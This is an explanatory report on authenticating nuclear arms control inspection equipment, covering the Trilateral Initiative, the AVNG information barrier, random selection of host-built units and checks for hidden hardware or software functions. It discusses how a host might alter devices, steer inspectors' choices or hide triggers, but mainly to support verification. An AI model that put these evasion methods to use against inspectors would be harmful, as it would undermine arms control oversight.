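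In return, the host has no secret key on its territory to steal and no sealed foreign computer to certify. This removes much of the conflict over who may look inside the box. The inspector still has to keep its list of settings secret, and has to come back and start again whenever the host legitimately needs to move something. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, apply a similar idea to the sensor, using a passive material whose structure secures the measurement. They argue that ordinary designs protect data only after the sensor has produced them, and assume that the sensor can be trusted.

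### Sensing intrusion by radio

Radio waves can also protect a single computer. Staat and colleagues put two antennas in a rack server, the type of machine that fills data centres and may also house AI accelerators. They measured how strongly signals passed between the antennas at 500 frequencies. For each frequency they compared the current strength *a* with the reference strength *b*:

*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²)

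*d* is 0 when the strengths are equal and 0.2 when one is twice the other. The system averages *d* over the frequencies and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold. To reduce noise, the researchers first took 300 measurements of the untouched server and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that varied most.

For ten days, a robot lowered a needle 1 mm thick into the running server at 117 positions while the processor alternated between idling and full load. A laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 positions (97 to 99 percent), and radio chips costing less than five dollars detected it at 90 to 108 (77 to 92 percent). Neither produced a false alarm, but the researchers had set the threshold just high enough to exclude every false alarm in the same data, so this result doesn't predict the false alarm rate on later days or in a hotter room. All 117 positions were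 in the part of the case that the antennas covered well. The needle could also reach about 50 positions outside that part, and detecting it there would require more antennas.

Moving parts make the method much less reliable. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested a desktop computer with a thinner needle and a much narrower band of frequencies. They added a small panel of 64 electronically switched reflectors to change the path of the waves, and then turned on a fan.

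| Reflector setting | Fan | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Raised to allow for fan | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | On | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned to ignore the fan | On | Reset with fan on | 0% | 23% |

Tuning the panel helps, but a false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent would be far too high for a device that erases its key. If each check were independent, the device would destroy its key after about 42 checks on average, possibly in less than an hour. Missing a fifth of the needles is also a poor result for a key store. At this stage, radio sensing looks more useful as a second layer that reports suspected tampering than as the trigger for erasure.

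A state might build an exact copy of the computer and use it to measure how an intrusion would change the signal, which Staat and colleagues had assumed an attacker could not work out. The panel also makes such a copy much less useful if the device switches the reflectors in a secret order. Against this stronger attacker, Shaygan Tabar and colleagues missed fewer than 10 percent of the needles at the best frequencies.

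### Independent assessments and the developers' replies

In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, Johnston and Warner conclude that tamper detection in many nuclear and non-nuclear security programmes is largely for show. They worked at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, on a team that tests security devices by trying to defeat them, and studied "many hundreds" of seals and many programmes that use them. They found that most of the seals had serious design flaws and were easy to defeat. The procedures for using the seals were inadequate, and the people who installed and inspected them almost always lacked the training to spot tampering reliably.

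They are especially dismissive of devices protected mainly by a mechanical switch or an adhesive label, which they consider about as good as no tamper detection. That criticism would apply to a box with only a lid switch, and it supports the decision to add foil and environmental sensors to newer designs. They count the enclosures around safeguards cameras as seals, so their general verdict covers those too.

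The paper gives no defeat rate and does not separate IAEA seals from commercial ones. Its references suggest that it dates from about 2010. It scores a typical nuclear seal programme against 25 warning signs and finds that 16 often apply. Both the list and the scoring are the paper's own, however, and it acknowledges that others could score the programme differently. Its claim about training seems the most robust, because a better seal would not help an inspector who does not know what to look for.

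Seal developers have not published a point-by-point answer, but their work answers some of the criticism. The IAEA says that an independent body assesses every sealing system the agency authorises, so that the agency can deal with weaknesses. White and colleagues write that commercial loop seals do not meet the agency's requirements, which suggests that results from a broad sample may overstate the weaknesses of the agency's own seals. They accept, however, that the longer a design stays in service, the longer an adversary can exploit any flaw it finds, and the metal cap had been in use for more than 45 years. They recommend replacing individual seals periodically and continuing to develop new designs. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) stresses the value of checking a seal in the field, which would reveal problems sooner.

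Johnston and Warner think better seals are possible, and their main advice is to bring in sceptical testers early and repeatedly, because it is usually too late to change a design that is nearly finished. Anheier, Benz and colleagues (2015), in *Fiber Optic Tamper Indicating Enclosure (TIE); A Case Study in Authentication*, took a similar approach to an enclosure for inspectors' equipment, changing the design repeatedly after exercises and consultations with experts. The IAEA could answer the critics more directly by publishing how often its assessors defeated each type of seal and how often inspectors noticed. It could do this without revealing the methods, though a host could still use the defeat rates to decide which seal to study first.

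## Who supplies and keeps the equipment

A seal can show that nobody has opened a device since the inspector sealed it, but not what condition the device was in before that. Suppose the host builds a radiation detector, and the inspector takes it into a private room for a week to check for a hidden switch, X-raying the circuit boards and reading the software. The inspector could have added a transmitter during that week, so the host now wants a private week of its own. After that, the inspector has to start again. MacArthur (2014), in *Warhead Confirmation*, sums up the problem as "Who gets it last?" Taking turns never settles it, because each examination gives the examiner a chance to tamper with the device.

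The two sides could examine the device together, but neither could do so thoroughly, because the most revealing tests often destroy what they test. *Defining the Questions*, by Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, assumes that once equipment has recorded classified information, it will never leave the host country and the inspector will never get to analyse it. The inspector therefore has to examine the device before its first sensitive measurement, or examine a different device.

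### Four ways to supply a device

The IAEA usually brings its own equipment. It designs, builds and authenticates an instrument, and the host can then certify it. This works well for spent fuel or nuclear waste, where the readings reveal nothing secret and the host has less to fear from a foreign instrument.

Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, think the host will most likely supply the equipment for monitoring warheads and their parts, and operate it while the inspector watches. The host can then be confident that the equipment won't leak secret information. But the inspector has to rely on equipment built by the state suspected of cheating, and often has very little time to look inside it.

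Buying from a third party removes some of the suspicion. Tolk recommends "blind buys", in which the purchaser orders hardware and software anonymously, including the compilers that turn source code into working programs. A manufacturer that doesn't know who its customer is has no reason to sabotage a particular order. Tolk also recommends buying enough processors and memory chips at the start to last the whole inspection regime, if possible from a single production lot, so that examiners can compare each chip with the others. But somebody still has to take delivery of the parts and assemble them, and whoever does could tamper with them.

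The host and the inspector can also develop the equipment together. Both then know what every part is for, and each keeps a reference copy to compare with later units. Hauck and colleagues think this might persuade the host's own scientists that authentication is in their interest, but warn that it takes patience, time and money. Joint design makes it harder to hide something in the plans, but it gives less protection against a change to a single finished unit, which will stand in a building the host controls.

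*An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes dividing a system into modules, so that one side can supply the module it cares about most and the other can still trust it. For example, the host might supply the electronics that handle the secret data, while the inspector supplies the part that signs the result. Benz and Tolk hope this will be a breakthrough after about 30 years of research on the problem.

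### Plutonium at Mayak

Much of that research began with a store for material from dismantled nuclear weapons, which the US Department of Defense agreed in 1992 to help Russia design at the Mayak nuclear complex in the Urals. By 1999 the plan was for one building that would hold 25,000 containers and up to 50 tonnes of plutonium, and would cost the United States $413 million. These figures come from *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

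The US government wanted to know that the plutonium was secure and would not go back into weapons. It also wanted evidence that the plutonium had come from weapons, which would show that Russia was dismantling them. Russian negotiators accepted measurements to show that the plutonium was weapons grade, but not measurements of its shape. They also said that Russia would reshape every component before sending it to Mayak, which would remove much of the evidence of where it came from. Russia refused a US request to measure the components before reshaping, pointing out that the United States was not paying for anything at the reshaping plant. It was also worried about what the measurements would reveal.

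The draft terms for Mayak gave US monitors fairly generous access. They could visit six times a year and download data from the sensors that Russian staff used to identify, scan and track each container. Once a year they could pick up to 120 storage shafts at random, about 4 percent of the total, check the tags on the containers inside and scan one container from each shaft. But Russia would own and run the equipment that produced much of the data, so the US Department of Defense needed a way to authenticate that data. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where Kouzes and Fuller worked, led a team from several US laboratories on this task.

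### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began a wider project, the Trilateral Initiative, to let the two countries place surplus weapons material under permanent IAEA monitoring. Under the existing voluntary agreements, a nuclear-armed state could withdraw its material at any time. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project from start to finish, describes it in *The Trilateral Initiative*.

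The three parties first had to decide how much the IAEA would try to prove, and they settled on accepting plutonium in secret forms without trying to show that it came from a warhead. A successful measurement would therefore be evidence about the material in a container, not evidence that anyone had dismantled a weapon. The parties could have restricted the scheme to material with no secret properties left, but converting everything first would have been slow and expensive. They could also have had inspectors follow each warhead from the moment it left its missile, but both governments considered that too risky.

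They also needed to know how large a loss the monitoring had to detect. They used a working figure of 1 percent of the inventory, which they thought could signal a strategic change. At Mayak that would be half a tonne of plutonium, enough for about 60 weapons by GAO's figures. If Russia had emptied 30 of the roughly 3,000 shafts to get it, a random check of 120 shafts would have had about a 71 percent chance of finding at least one empty shaft.

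### Why the measurement needed a barrier

The standard IAEA instruments would have measured the plutonium accurately enough to reveal secret information. A gamma-ray spectrum shows the proportions of the plutonium isotopes, which Russia treats as secret. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, reports that British researchers later found that raw radiation data might reveal parts of a warhead's design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states to help others make nuclear weapons, and most IAEA members have no nuclear weapons. The working group looked for a method that could not pick up anything secret but did not find one.

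It chose an information barrier instead, which would show the inspector only whether an item passed each of three tests:

- The container holds plutonium.
- There is no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239, which indicates weapons-grade material.
- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed minimum.

The third test needs two instruments. A neutron counter responds mainly to plutonium-240, because that isotope emits many more neutrons than plutonium-239. Suppose the counter measures 120 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma-ray detector measures a ratio of 0.06. The container then holds 120 / 0.06 = 2,000 grams of plutonium-239, or about 2,120 grams in all if the small amounts of other isotopes are ignored. If the minimum is 2 kilograms, the inspector sees three green lights, while the numbers 0.06 and 2,120 stay inside the system.

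*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design that experts from all three parties had provisionally agreed on, called the AVNG after its neutron and gamma-ray instruments. Shielding stops signals from getting in or out. The computers have no disk drives. Their programs are stored in read-only memory, and secret data go only into memory that loses its contents without power. A separate circuit, the "security watchdog", cuts the power if anyone opens the system during a secret measurement. The operator has a few simple switches and no keyboard.

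An inspector who sees only coloured lights has little reason to believe them. The AVNG therefore also has an open mode, in which the inspector measures a non-secret sample and sees the full spectrum and the calculated mass. This is useful only if the system behaves the same way in secure mode. In the version Russia eventually built, one computer controls the mode and another does the measuring, and no information can pass from the first to the second. The mode therefore can't trigger a hidden switch in the measuring computer. The radiation from a familiar test sample still might, so separating the computers makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out.

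The barrier also made repairs harder. Early prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, where nobody could see diagnostic information, so the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested a private display of error codes for the host. That would help with maintenance but give one side a private view into the equipment, so the design would need another barrier to assure the inspector that the host could only read the codes.

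### What the partners built and demonstrated

US laboratories built the first prototype and showed it to the other parties at Los Alamos in June 1999. They demonstrated a second the following summer, outside the Trilateral Initiative but to many of the same Russian experts. It tested six properties instead of three, and the Russians watched it measure a real component of a US nuclear weapon. In 2014 MacArthur called this the only measurement of its kind ever performed.

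Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, explain that the United States, Russia and the IAEA all took part in the initial design of the AVNG. The United States paid for it, and the Russian weapons institute VNIIEF built it in the closed city of Sarov. VNIIEF relied more on software to control the release of information than US designers had. This probably made the system harder to authenticate, since it is easiest to hide something in programmable parts.

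VNIIEF demonstrated the system to US observers over three days in June 2009. The observers sat in a conference room in an unrestricted area, connected by telephone, while Russian operators ran the tests in a secure area and filmed everything. In the afternoons the observers watched the video with Russian experts there to answer questions.

In *AVNG Authentication Features*, Thron, MacArthur and colleagues describe how the observers checked that the video was genuine. Each morning they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and then looked for it in that day's video. They telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. They also chose which plutonium sample the operators would measure next, and once asked them to run a calibration with an empty container instead of the one with the radioactive sources. The readings changed as expected.

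These checks were good evidence that the film was new and that the operators were responding to live requests, but much weaker evidence about what was inside the cabinets. For that, the observers relied on years of joint design meetings and on the plutonium samples, which also came from Russia. Mayak made the samples, and another Russian institute measured them and sent the data to the United States for checking. The samples then travelled to Sarov in sealed containers. The US team knew the design very well but never had a unit to itself.

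### Why none of it entered routine use

The AVNG was meant to lead to an instrument for the store at Mayak, but by the time it worked, the Trilateral Initiative had been over for almost seven years. Shea writes that in November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to a model verification agreement, and that the arrangements for Mayak and for a US store at Savannah River were essentially settled. Then the new Bush and Putin administrations lost interest. In 2002 they declared the Initiative a success and ended it, leaving each country to make its own agreement with the IAEA.

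Cliff and colleagues give further reasons. The United States wanted both countries to submit similar amounts of plutonium in similar forms, but it planned to submit whole weapon cores, while Russia planned to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement but did not get it. A separate US–Russian plutonium agreement in 2000 drew attention away.

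The working group concluded in its final report that "no technical problem" would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. Yet Shea later listed the authentication of instruments among the unresolved issues, according to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, an account from the Vienna research centre VCDNP. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the first refers to measuring plutonium behind a barrier, which the prototypes could do. The group had not agreed on how one party could authenticate a device without making the others trust it less. This was a serious problem, but the project seems to have ended for political reasons before anyone had to solve it.

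The Mayak store opened without the AVNG. *Mayak Production Association*, a profile by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that the two governments resolved their disagreements over transparency, access and liability before the first material arrived in 2006. It wasn't clear at the time what, if anything, they had agreed.

Russia did accept routine measurements where less was at stake. Under a deal to buy uranium from Russian weapons, US monitors visited three Russian plants and used equipment there to check whether the uranium was weapons grade, according to another 1999 GAO study. Russia was selling that uranium and converting it to reactor fuel, so it had a commercial reason to let the buyer check.

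The main US–Russian weapons treaty, New START, never needed an information barrier. After it entered into force in 2011, inspectors used radiation detectors only to confirm that objects declared to be non-nuclear were non-nuclear, and detecting nothing reveals no design secrets. Under a treaty that limited warheads in storage, inspectors would need to confirm that an object is a warhead, but no such treaty is expected soon. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, note that the last arms control treaty between the two countries has expired with nothing to replace it, and they worry that future negotiators will lack the skills to design another.

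### Examining a copy

Before it closed, the trilateral group considered two ways to supply equipment. The IAEA could build the system, but a state's review of it might take as long as 18 months. Alternatively, the states could build several copies, and the IAEA would take away a sample to examine and seal the rest. The group thought the second option more workable.

The 2012 proposal by MacArthur and colleagues develops this idea into a full procedure, which lets the host certify and the inspector authenticate without taking turns on the same device:

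1. The two sides design the equipment together.
2. The host builds several identical units and certifies all of them, with as much private access as it wants.
3. The inspector chooses one unit at random for use and one or more to take away. The others go into storage under joint seal as spares.
4. The inspector examines the units it took in its own laboratory and can take them to pieces.
5. Both sides test the chosen unit together at the host's site.
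6. They use it for the treaty measurement.

The host is still the last to be alone with the unit that goes into use, so it can be sure that the inspector has added nothing. But while the host is alone with the units, it does not know which one the inspector will choose. The inspector gets unlimited private access, but only to units that have never been near a warhead and never will be.

The joint test in the fifth step adds only limited assurance. A realistic test needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which will belong to the host, and it is hard to keep the host from knowing which sample is in the machine. An electronic pulse generator could test everything downstream of the detector by imitating its signals, but it could not test the detector itself.

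If the laboratory examination takes months, the inspector has to either leave the chosen unit idle under seal or use it before the results are in. An alteration found later would still expose the host's tampering, but the warheads the unit had passed might no longer exist to be measured again.

### The odds of getting an altered unit through

Suppose the host supplies ten units and secretly alters two of them. The inspector installs one unit and takes three back to its laboratory. Assume for now that the laboratory finds any alteration in those three.

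The inspector installs an altered unit with probability 2/10. Nine units are then left, one of them altered, and the inspector leaves that one behind with probability 6/9. The host therefore gets an altered unit installed without detection with probability

2/10 × 6/9 = 2/15, or about 13 percent.

The host escapes detection altogether only if all three units that go home are clean, so the inspector catches it with probability

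1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) = 8/15, or about 53 percent.

In the remaining third of cases, both altered units end up among the six spares and may be used later. The table gives the results for other numbers.

| Units altered | Altered unit installed, host not caught | Host caught | Altered units only among the spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 70.8% | 16.7% |
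| 5 | 6.0% | 91.7% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The host's best choice is two, and even then it is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed. If it tried this with five separate batches, it would have about a 2 percent chance of never being caught.

The inspector can improve these odds by taking more units home. Taking six instead of three would give it an 87 percent chance of catching a host that altered two units. But a host that altered only one would still have a one in ten chance of success, however many units the inspector examined, because that is the chance that the altered unit is the one in use. Only a larger batch would reduce this risk, to 2 percent with 50 units, but it would also cost more.

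The host's chance of success depends on how reliably the laboratory detects alterations. If it recognised only half of the altered units it examined, a host that altered two would succeed 17 percent of the time, and one that altered five would succeed 23 percent of the time. These figures probably understate the risk, since a trick that escapes notice in one unit is likely to escape notice in all of them, and a host with such a trick could alter all ten.

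In *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues similarly argue that random selection changes the authentication problem rather than solving it. The inspector gains time and a good laboratory, but must be certain that the unit in use and the unit at home are still identical, which is difficult when one is a large machine deep inside another country. They suggest building detectors from modules, such as a neutron counter made of six separate slabs, so the inspector can take home one slab instead of the whole machine. The modules should not be too small, because small things are easier to lose track of.

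Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful tool for authentication, while MacArthur advises using it only when necessary because it is complex and expensive. Both judgements seem fair. Random selection is probably the only way to give an inspector private access to host-built equipment, but nobody can use a unit again after the inspector takes it home.

A signing device should also generate its own private key after it is selected, while both sides watch. Random selection can only check features that every copy shares, and the private key must not be one of them. If all ten units came with the same key, the host could have copied it from any of them before handing them over.

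### Interfering with the choice

The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses freely and that the chosen unit is the one that gets installed. Hauck and colleagues question both assumptions, drawing on research into stage magic. People often fail to notice that one object has replaced another if something such as a fire alarm, a medical emergency or a birthday cake distracts them at the right moment.

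A host can also steer the choice without sleight of hand. Inspectors who are short of time tend to take whatever is convenient, such as the two units with the longest power cords. A host that can predict this knows which units to leave alone and which to alter. The inspectors may still believe they chose at random.

Inspectors can choose units with dice or a random number generator. They can pick all the units they need together and only then decide which one to use and which to take home, sometimes swapping them at the last minute. They should put each unit into a tamper-indicating enclosure as soon as they choose it. Hauck and colleagues also propose that inspectors decide as a group of equals, so that the host cannot control the choice by influencing one senior person.

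### Storage under two seals

Between visits, the chosen unit and the spares stay in the host's building under a joint seal. Each side puts its own seal on the same container or room and keeps its own record of what that seal looks like. Neither side can get in alone without breaking the other's seal. On the next visit, both sides check their seals before anyone opens the container or room.

The inspector depends on this arrangement far more than the host does, because the host already controls the building and can escort every visitor. Kouzes and Fuller would therefore add a camera that watches the sealed equipment, so that the host would have to defeat the seal and the camera at the same time to reach the unit unnoticed. They would give the same protection to the inspectors' radioactive test sources, since a host that swapped one could make a faulty detector look accurate.

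When a part fails, the inspector picks one replacement at random from the store and takes another home to examine. Each repair therefore uses two spares, so the six in the example would cover only three repairs. The parties need to estimate the failure rate before they decide how many units to build, because a later batch would have to go through certification and selection from the beginning.

They also need to agree in advance what happens when a seal breaks, since a leaking roof or a forklift can break one by accident. If the unit inside has never measured anything secret, the inspector can take it home for examination and draw another from the store. If it has measured something secret, it cannot leave the country, and the inspector can do little more than check it on site while the host watches. Retiring the unit is safer, if there are still sealed spares to choose from.

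## Inspecting hardware and software for hidden functions

Taking apart randomly selected units deters a cheating host only if the inspector's laboratory can recognise an altered one. The laboratory has to show that the device does everything the parties agreed and nothing else. Tests with known radioactive sources and simulated signals can show that a detector counts correctly, but they are a poor way to find a hidden switch. If the switch responds to a single 64-bit pattern in the input, a laboratory testing a million patterns a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. The laboratory therefore has to study how the device is built.

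### From requirements to finished device

Brotz proposes that examiners follow a device through its development instead of waiting for the finished product. The parties first agree on requirements specific enough that any function missing from the list is forbidden. Examiners then compare the output of each design stage with the last output they accepted. For a circuit board, the chain runs as follows:

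1. Designers draw a schematic, which shows the components and their connections. Examiners compare it with the requirements.
2. Software turns the schematic into a netlist, a list of which pins connect to which. Examiners compare it with the schematic.
3. Designers produce a board layout, which fixes the position of every component and copper track. Examiners compare it with the netlist.
4. A factory makes the board and fits the components. Examiners compare the result with the layout.

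If a host engineer draws a radio receiver into the schematic, examiners can ask which requirement it serves. If the engineer adds it during layout, examiners will find tracks that match nothing in the netlist. But if examiners accept an altered schematic, every later stage will match it, because they now use that schematic as the reference.

Software goes through similar steps, from requirements to source code to compiled program. One partner could also build the device alone and present it for examination when finished. Brotz expects this approach to be harder and to leave more doubt, because examiners would have to compare a finished machine directly with a list of functions.

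Some of these comparisons are exact and require the output to be identical to a trusted ("golden") copy, as when inspectors compare a program's hash with that of the copy. A functional comparison is necessary when no trusted copy exists yet, or when the output can legitimately vary, since two compilers can turn the same source code into different machine code. The examiner then has to work out what the output does and compare that with the reference.

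An output that passes a functional comparison can serve as the trusted copy for later exact comparisons. Brotz applies this to hardware too. Examiners check one finished board thoroughly against its layout, then compare later boards with it. This saves a great deal of work, but boards can't match as exactly as files can, because solder joints and component batches always differ a little.

### Scoring a functional comparison

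Functional comparisons are not conclusive, and in 2019 many of the tools for making them were still research projects or did not exist. Brotz suggests scoring each method on two measures. A "positive" result means that the output matches its reference, which favors the host.

sensitivity = faithful outputs accepted / all faithful outputs

specificity = altered outputs rejected / all altered outputs

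Researchers measure sensitivity by putting several honest designs through the same process and counting how many the method accepts. They measure specificity by adding or removing parts of a circuit in a netlist, producing a layout from the altered version, and comparing that layout with the original netlist.

A method that accepts 95 of 100 faithful layouts and rejects 90 of 100 altered ones has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. It wrongly rejects 5 percent of faithful layouts, which harms honest hosts. A device that has to pass six such comparisons would fail at least one of them about a quarter of the time, even with nothing wrong. The method also accepts 10 percent of altered layouts, which helps a host that cheats.

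Specificity is the less reliable number because it depends on which alterations the testers thought of, and a state would look for the alterations that the method handles worst. Small tests are also weak evidence, since a method that catches all 30 alterations in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10 percent. Brotz recommends that one organisation develop the equipment and another the inspection methods, with blind tests between them. This would at least stop the testers from choosing only alterations they know they can find.

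### Rules for equipment that examiners can understand

Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) set out rules for the equipment that Russia was to build for the plutonium store at Mayak in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, written for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They begin with cost, arguing that if the inspector cannot establish that the equipment is credible, it would be cheaper to trust the host's declaration about the containers than its declaration about the equipment. Their basic requirement is complete openness about all hardware and software, and many of the detailed rules remove places where something could be hidden.

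| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Disable unused ports, preferably by grounding the lines | A trigger signal could enter through them |
| Eliminate or disable unused memory | It could hold unexamined software or stored data |
| Use printed circuit boards, never hand-wired ones | Examiners would have to trace each wire with a meter |
| Use little or no operating system | Examiners could hardly detect a change in something so complex |
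| Run the program from a chip that accepts only one programming | It makes later changes difficult |
| Prefer single-board computers to laptops | Laptops are hard to see into and easy to damage |

Permitted inputs can also trigger a hidden function. An operator could signal the software by varying the interval between two button presses, or the host could use a container's bar code or weight. Examiners therefore have to consider every input the host can influence, including those the device needs to work.

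A rigged device that is always asked for the same firmware hash could store the correct answer. Geelhood and colleagues would have the inspector supply a fresh value, which the device hashes together with its software, so it needs the genuine software to compute the answer. A rigged device could still keep a clean copy in spare memory for this calculation while running other software, which is another reason to leave no memory unused.

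Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed earlier information barriers and found that most project teams discussed simplicity but few achieved it. One US system from the period of the Trilateral Initiative used five computers. Its successor used one, but ran Windows XP Embedded and other commercial software. Such choices save time during construction, but Geelhood and colleagues had warned that they create much more work for whoever has to reverse-engineer the code.

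### Compiling the program again

Even if the source code contains nothing wrong that an inspector can find, the inspector still has to confirm that the device runs that code. Geelhood and colleagues require the host to hand over the commented source, the compiled program, a working copy of the compiler and full build instructions. The inspector's team compiles the source itself, and the result must exactly match both the program the host supplied and the one installed in the device. Software developers call this a reproducible build. It lets the team check whether programs are identical, which is easier than determining whether machine code functions the same way as its source code.

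Comparing builds fails if the compiler is rigged, because both sides would then produce the same altered program. Geelhood and colleagues prefer an open-source compiler for this reason, and Tolk's anonymous purchases would also cover compilers. A matching build also doesn't show that the source code is free of hidden functions. Someone has to read the code to check, which is one reason the guidelines forbid unused code, unused variables and programs that modify themselves.

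### Pictures of circuit boards

Inspectors can check circuit boards for changes by blink comparison, a method from astronomy that aligns two photographs and switches rapidly between them so that anything that has changed appears to flicker. Pitts, Dahl and colleagues (2003), in *A Case Study of Selected Photographic Inspection Techniques for a Transparency Regime*, tried this with consumer cameras on seals and modified circuit boards. Software stretched one image to fit the other, so inspectors could use hand-held cameras if the two photographs had a similar scale and angle. If the host objected to a memory card leaving the room, the inspectors could print the pictures and scan them elsewhere.

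A photograph of a modern circuit board doesn't show the copper layers buried inside it. At Los Alamos, Esch, Desimone and Lakis examined X-ray images as a way to inspect boards in *Preliminary report for using X-rays as verification and authentication tool*. Sandia National Laboratories has studied computed tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-rays. Its engineers found that a trusted reference image made comparisons quicker and more reliable, but that fine tracks and the mixture of dense and light materials made boards difficult to assess. In *Laser Based Ultrasound for Verification of Circuit Card Assemblies*, Good, Glass and colleagues (2024) investigated using sound waves to compare a board with its reference design.

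These methods are well suited to finding an added component or a rerouted track. They reveal much less about what each chip does, and chips perform most of a modern instrument's functions.

### Programmable chips

*Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of processor by cost and by how many unneeded functions they have. A general-purpose processor is cheap but has many functions that a treaty instrument never needs. A chip designed for one task has few spare functions but costs a lot to make in small numbers. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) falls between the two. Its logic blocks have no fixed role until someone loads a configuration file, called a bitstream, that connects them into a particular circuit.

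Buying an FPGA as a standard product also makes it difficult for the manufacturer to plan an alteration that would turn a failed warhead measurement into a pass, because the manufacturer does not know what circuit the chip will implement. The host could still replace the chip or its bitstream after purchase.

Designers describe the circuit in code, and software converts it into a netlist and then into the bitstream. *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders, 2024) points out that the conversion tools are typically proprietary and closed, which makes it hard to show that the bitstream matches the source code. An inspector can repeat the conversion with the same tools and get the same file, but would have to trust the tools.

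*FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), which Sandia National Laboratories in the US wrote with Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, covers the case where an inspector has to trust a host's chip. The two laboratories expect its conclusions to hold when a host has to trust an inspector's chip, too. Their framework also requires that nobody alter the system during operation. Many FPGAs reload their bitstream whenever the power comes on, so one inspection before installation is not enough. Geelhood and colleagues prefer FPGAs that can be programmed only once.

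Sandia National Laboratories' 2019 patent *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification* describes a way to check a chip while it runs. The designers include a small verifier circuit in the bitstream. This circuit and an external device use a shared key to start matching sequence generators, whose outputs agree as long as the chip is running the approved configuration. The inspector does not have to read out the bitstream. But the designers must tie the verifier circuit closely to the rest of the configuration, or a host could change the measuring logic and leave the verifier running.

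Functional tests are also useful. Hurd and Ott (2014), in *FPGA Authentication*, replaced the neutron detectors, their amplifiers and a radioactive source with a small, cheap computer that simulates a source moving past two detectors and updates the signals every tenth of a second. An examiner can use it to test the FPGA against movements that would be awkward to stage with real material.

In the most recent Sandia design, described in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024), the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it. Each side also brings its own unit for receiving the non-secret result. The host can be confident that its own hardware has no hidden transmitter, but it still has to examine the firmware. The inspector knows what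 the firmware is supposed to compute but still depends on the host's chip to run it correctly.

### Electronics simple enough to inspect

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a current processor. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors. The design's age matters as much as its size, since a manufacturer in the 1970s could hardly have prepared a back door for a warhead inspection that nobody had yet planned.

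The prototype records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two or three minutes at the expected rate, and sorts them by energy into 12 broad bins. It then compares the measured counts *M*ᵢ with a template *T*ᵢ from a trusted item:

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

If the template has 20,000 counts in one bin and the measurement has 20,600, that bin adds 600² / 20,000 = 18 to the total. Random variation alone would give a total of about 12 over all 12 bins. The researchers set the limit at 100 and made 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium-137 added. The test clearly separated the two groups. The program is about 4,000 bytes long, short enough for a person to read in full.

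These were laboratory sources, and two of the prototype's circuit cards are new. One has a commercial high-voltage module, although the researchers say that ordinary parts could replace it. A host could also put a modern chip in an old package, and a manufacturer still makes the 6502. Kütt and Glaser therefore plan to look for ways to confirm a chip's design by X-ray microscopy or to establish its age. The processor also runs at only 1 MHz, which is fast enough for a pass-or-fail test during a visit but would make it a poor choice for signing a continuous stream of data.

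Sandia has removed the computer from the measurement. Marleau (2025), the final summary report on the COGNIZANT project, describes two instruments, one for neutrons and one for gamma rays, that test whether two objects are identical. A detector sits inside a rotating mask with one object on each side. The pattern on one half of the mask is the inverse of the pattern on the other half, so if the mask lets through 70 percent of the radiation from one object, it lets through 30 percent from the other.

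If each object would give 10,000 counts without the mask, then at one mask position the detector records 7,000 from the first object and 3,000 from the second, for a total of 10,000. The total is the same when the mask has turned halfway round. If the second object would instead give 12,000 counts, the totals are 10,600 and 11,400, and this change reveals that the objects differ. Differences in shape show up in a similar way.

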